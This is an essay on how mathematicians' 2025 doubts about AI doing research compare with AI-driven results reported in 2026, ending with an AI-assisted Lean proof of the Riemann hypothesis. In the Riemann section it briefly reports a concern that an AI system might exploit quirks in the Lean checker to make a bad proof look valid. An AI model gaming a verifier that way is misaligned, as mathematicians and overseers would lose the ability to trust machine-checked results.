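Mathematicians were telling students not to confuse contests with research long before machines could do either. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes a 2003 interview in which Terence Tao, who won IMO gold at 13, said that beginners' impressions of professional mathematics "may be quite different from the reality". Decades earlier, G. H. Hardy had complained that examiners for the Tripos, Cambridge University's mathematics examination, tried to test for originality. Hardy thought this was hopeless because mathematicians can show originality only by producing something original, which nobody can expect of a student in an exam.

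Timothy Gowers (2011), who later marked AlphaProof's solutions, compared IMO problems with research problems in a book chapter. He accepted that they differ partly because research uses university-level concepts that the IMO excludes, but argued that there are more fundamental differences. He took his examples from Ramsey theory, which has supplied problems of both kinds.

Ramsey theory studies how large a collection has to be before some pattern must appear in it. At a party of six, there are always three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers. To prove this, pick one guest, Ann. She either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If two of those three know each other, they form a trio of acquaintances with Ann. If no two of them do, those three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. A good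 student can find this proof in minutes. Finding how many guests are needed to guarantee six mutual acquaintances or six mutual strangers is a research problem. It uses no harder concepts than the first question, but in 2011 mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 102 and 165.

By 2016 people repeated the warning so often that Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, called it "the Mantra". His verdict was "It's true. And I wish people would stop saying it." Nobody tells a ping-pong champion that table tennis isn't tennis, he argued, so why say the equivalent to someone who has just won the IMO? (Some critics did think contests were bad for mathematics. mathbabe (2011), in *math contests kind of suck*, wanted money to go to collaborative, exploratory mathematics instead.)

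Chen also pointed out that many contestants become researchers, and that few would if contests and research had nothing in common. This is weak evidence about AI systems, which can get a gold-medal score without the curiosity, persistence and decades ahead to learn that a teenage winner probably has. Those advantages may explain the winner's later research better than the medal does.

This objection had been standard advice to students for years before July 2025, and the people who gave it first applied it to human medalists, so nobody invented it to explain away a machine's success.

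### Warnings from the summer of 2025

Kevin Buzzard thought it not at all certain that machines that could solve IMO problems would go on to make progress in research. Scientific American quotes him recalling that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". His example suggests a delay more than a barrier, though, since he did become a research mathematician.

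In a more detailed statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on July 21, Daniel Litt called the gold-level result "immensely impressive". He asked whether it meant that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "clearly on the horizon", and answered "Obviously not." Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed several likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of these might be overcome soon, or might already have been.

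Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University who had once narrowly missed the US olympiad team, wrote the Scientific American article that quoted Buzzard. She similarly said that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. When she asked chatbots about her own field, their arguments were usually right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she had tried made the same mistake about a type of infinite-dimensional category. She would therefore accept an AI system's proof only if she could verify it herself or a program such as Lean had checked it.

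To show what a checker could do, Riehl imagined getting a letter from Erode, India, full of unfamiliar mathematics, like the one Srinivasa Ramanujan sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. She would need hours to tell whether it was brilliant or nonsense. If the letter were written in Lean, a program could check the logic, and she would only have to understand the statement of the theorem.

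Davis and Marcus were the most dismissive about the near future. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, and they called this "pure fantasy". They pointed out that the only theorem of even middling importance an AI system had proved by itself was the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. But they wrote "Only time will tell" about whether the gold-level result would matter for research, and they asked the companies to say whether their methods worked on other kinds of problems.

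People often treated two separate claims as one. Buzzard's story implies only that a gold medal is poor evidence of research ability, while "pure fantasy" is a claim about how far off that ability was. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### What gold-level models did with open problems

The fairest test of whether contest skill carries over to research is what the gold-level generation of models could do on open problems, before companies replaced those models with better ones. The first place to look is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's database of problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands.

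Some of these problems are open mainly because few people have looked at them. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that this favors machines. An AI system can try 1,000 problems, and solving even 1% of them would produce ten good papers, which he considered a fantastic year's work for a mathematician. The solutions are real, but judging the system's ability also requires counting the 990 failures, which are easily forgotten.

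Early reports also credited AI with different kinds of work. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog from late 2025, describes how two mathematicians resolved problem 707 by ordinary mathematics before ChatGPT wrote the Lean version of their proof. The Lean version was useful, and it was the kind of checking Riehl wanted, but AI didn't solve the problem.

In early 2026 Litt told Epoch AI that AI systems had resolved a few open problems, some without help. He judged these problems about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. For deep open problems, he always asked the models for ideas first, but the ideas were "almost always nonsense". He doubted that the models were raising mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two.

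Litt also noticed that the models' ability depended heavily on the subject. On a combinatorics question, they produced a real attempt at a solution. In algebraic geometry, their knowledge exceeded that of most graduate students, but they mostly searched for a published result and went one or two steps beyond it. The models did best where research looked most like a contest, which is roughly what one would expect if they had learned to solve contest problems and were then applied to research.

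Half a year after the gold-level scores, Buzzard and Litt were right about what those scores showed. Skill at timed problems had carried over to some neglected problems about as hard as contest problems, but not to the problems mathematicians cared about most.

### From unit distances to the Drop

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

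The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat sheet. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a well-chosen grid does slightly better. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. For any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to be less than *n* raised to that power once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed power above 1.

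Kontorovich said the model had found the counterexample autonomously and that it would have been a brilliant contribution from a person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers noted that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution. People also build on earlier work and still get credit for their own results. Within about a week, human mathematicians had used the ideas in the counterexample to disprove a conjecture about sums and products.

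On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time.

This time, it was much less clear how much people had contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof, and the announcement started a dispute about credit. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster nevertheless called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", comparing it to the computer's defeat of the world chess champion. In November, he and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that a flow can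 break down with no outside force acting on the fluid. Williams describes their result as stronger than OpenAI's.

Lean had checked OpenAI's proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates how long it would have taken people to put the proof into Lean. If a textbook page takes a week and a research page takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate is very rough, but even if it is ten times too high, the kind of checking Riehl wanted had gone from impractical to routine in about a year.

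OpenAI then released hundreds of results on October 6, in what mathematicians call "the Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results, while Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 that OpenAI had split into 719 files. Huiberts, who works on optimization, objected that the papers poorly credited earlier ideas and that some contained errors serious enough to require retraction.

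The best of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, went far beyond any list of neglected problems. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of notoriously difficult problems. OpenAI also supplied a Lean version of the proof. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

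The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month is the clearest evidence that a machine had worked alone. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which you make *n* yes-or-no choices to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of *n*, but the hypothesis said that no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

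OpenAI published its refutation on October 26 with a Lean-checked proof. Anthropic also published a refutation. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

It is harder to tell how much people contributed to OpenAI's results, because the company has listed no human authors on its mathematical papers since May. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of the papers was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

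As far as outsiders can tell, the systems behind these results were newer language models of the same general type as the gold-level systems of 2025. Their success shows that this type of system could get much further, which Davis and Marcus had seen little reason to assume. It doesn't prove that contest skill turned into research skill, because the companies may have trained the newer models on research mathematics, or on something else that mattered more.

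### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as you count upward, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are up to any point. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prediction is never off by much more than the square root of the number you have counted to. For example, there are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error there to roughly a million.

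In August 2026 there was little sign that a proof was coming. Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis and had instead found a result about a related question, which Anthropic published. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalization to a family of related functions.

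His approach came from a simpler setting, called function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial to show that a set has few points. The polynomial is zero *m* times at every point in the set, in the sense that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* can have at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so the set has at most *d*/*m* points. For a given *d*, a larger *m* gives a lower limit.

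Differentiating a polynomial makes its repeated zeros easy to detect, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He had thought of combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and guided Claude to a setting where they might work. Claude then suggested that a calculation covering primes up to *X* needed a chain of about √*X* lifts, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

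Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he claims the opening ideas for himself. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it. Quanta Magazine wrote that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result connected with Stepanov's method, to November 16.

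The proof has no ordinary paper. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The day after the announcement, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had accepted every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library also endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis.

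In a Lean forum discussion in December 2025, before Alpöge's proof, Rute (2025) warned that every unproved assumption a proof imports makes it twice as hard to trust. He also worried that an AI system might exploit quirks in Lean to make a bad proof look good. Alpöge says his proof imports no unproved assumptions, and using several checkers guards against a quirk in any one of them.

This is very close to Riehl's imaginary letter from Erode. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that Lean was the only reason to take it seriously. The machine met Riehl's demand, which was reasonable because without the checker, mathematicians might well have thrown away a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

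(A mathematician named Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile been working on a separate proof without AI. His manuscript is more than 900 pages long, and he says it still has problems.)

### How far off was research?

The proof makes Litt's July 2025 statement look more wrong than it was. He had denied that a proof was *clearly* on the horizon, and he was right. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one in the 2040s, and the week before the announcement they expected it in 2035. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Litt had also said that the obstacles might fall soon, though few people who repeated his phrase "obviously not" would have remembered that.

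Litt did worse when he gave numbers. In the Epoch AI interview, he put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is a chance of about 1.6% in the first year. He predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years, and expected people and machines together to solve one at most. By the end of November 2026, there were solutions to two Millennium problems.

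Litt could still argue that neither solution was autonomous, since Alpöge guided the Riemann proof and people dispute the credit for Navier–Stokes. His forecast included the word "autonomously", so he wouldn't be changing his criterion. But the rest of the forecast was about whether anyone would solve these problems at all, and this argument wouldn't defend that part.

Litt's other test was a bet, and few skeptics have been so specific in advance about what would impress them. He had offered three-to-one odds that by early 2030 no AI system would be able to autonomously and repeatedly write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, for about $100,000 each. But he told Epoch AI that repetition probably wouldn't matter if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

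In the same interview, Litt said he had come to think the bet measured the wrong thing. He had meant it to show whether machines would become better than people at research in general. Then he noticed that some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* every year without making him redundant, because they are good at different things. Litt said this before any machine had passed, and his evidence against the test came from human mathematicians, so his objection is less likely to be an excuse.

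Davis and Marcus can defend "pure fantasy" on a technicality. Schmidt had allowed only a year, and by July 2026 AI had produced one somewhat famous counterexample, which doesn't make a system a world-class mathematician. But the Navier–Stokes solution came about 14 months after they wrote, and people who call a prediction a fantasy usually mean more than that it will come true a few months late. Their argument from the record since 1996 was also weak, because a long run without successes is weak evidence about a new kind of system that has just improved enormously.

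Riehl's comparison of nine hours with nine years has proved no better as a measure of the gap between Olympiad problems and research. Litt told Epoch AI that he didn't like judging difficulty by how long people take. A problem may stay open for nine years because it is hard, or because the few people who understand it are busy. He also thought in early 2026 that no model could do a task that takes a person six months, which was a better description of the obstacle and probably true at the time.

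Forecasters were surprised too, so it is unfair to single out these skeptics for misjudging how long it would take. Even after Navier–Stokes, superforecasters put the chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year at 10%. But although the gap between contests and research was real, machines crossed it in about a year, which counts against anyone who took the gap as a reason to be confident that they would need decades.

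Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, conceded that skeptics could reasonably ask of the earlier results whether the companies had tried a great many problems and reported the ones that happened to suit machines. That question doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been naming it in advance for decades.

### Questions, theories and explanations

Long before the Riemann proof, Litt listed what he considered signs of high-quality research: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the beginnings of a theory, or a new technique. He told Epoch AI that he hadn't seen any of these from a machine. He also said that human mathematicians "make friends" with a new object by playing with examples until they develop a feel for it, whereas a model could only look up the paper.

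Some of these demands weren't new. In 2020, Daniel Selsam said that mathematics is harder than Go partly because a mathematician has to find the best game to play. In May 2025, Buzzard said that nobody had yet seen a machine have a decisive new idea. However, the obstacles Litt listed in July 2025 were mostly about working reliably for a long time, and he didn't mention definitions or theories. He was emphasizing definitions and theories more by early 2026, when AI had solved only minor open problems, so he wasn't reacting to its solutions of famous ones.

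He had also said that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the finished proof. But he noted that this tempts people to cheat by deciding, once they see a machine's proof, that the problem can't have been so hard.

Machines have probably produced a new technique, one of the items on Litt's list. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof is strong evidence of this, and so is how quickly people reused the unit distance counterexample. There is much less evidence that machines can ask good questions. The famous results of 2026 all answered questions that people had posed, some more than a century ago.

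Work on elliptic curves, a type of equation with deep links to number theory, is one example. Each curve has a "rank", which measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that they used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. A higher record is interesting mainly because nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit.

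Skeptics were also asking for better explanations in July 2025, when Davis and Marcus complained that OpenAI's model solved the olympiad's geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra, while Google DeepMind's gave a classical argument. They accepted that the proof deserved full marks, but thought the model would make a poor teacher. Huiberts extends the demand to research, arguing that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and to say which steps are new. She points out that journals send back human authors' papers that fail to do this. The standard is fair in that it treats AI and humans equally, though a proof can be valid even if it is badly explained.

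On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". He said the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers already know how well their methods work. Mathematicians had hoped to learn from the ideas needed to solve the problem.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to storytelling. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed and said that understanding and storytelling are "what we have always valued". He gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Few people need to know whether the theorem is true, but attempts to prove it opened up whole areas of number theory.

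"Always" is a bit too strong, because mathematicians have also offered million-dollar prizes for proofs and built careers on them. A student who told good stories but proved nothing would not have had much of a career. Vakil seemed to recognize this when he said that the field had relied on "various proxies" and that AI was forcing people to examine them. His position is probably sincere and has a long history, but it is hard to test because nobody at the congress said what would count as a machine telling a good mathematical story. Litt, by contrast, listed what a machine would have to produce.

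Venkatesh doubted that it made sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians value now, because using the machines would change what mathematicians value. He was unusually frank in saying in advance that the standard would shift, but this also means that no result could show him to be wrong.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from November 20 by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about fluids without friction comes first because it has a paper that people can read. The new Navier–Stokes proof comes second. Its paper is rougher, but its strategy is clear and experts had expected it: find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean, although Tao notes that mathematicians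 can at least ask Alpöge about it.

As mathematicians digest the proof, they will learn more about whether the machines have built a theory. In March 2026, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. His first impression in November was that the proof uses the full power of modern number theory. Alpöge expects other people to simplify it enormously. They may find a new theory in its 17 million lines, which would mean that a machine had helped produce one of the things on Litt's list. But if the proof is only an ingenious assembly of known results, mathematicians were wrong about what the problem required.
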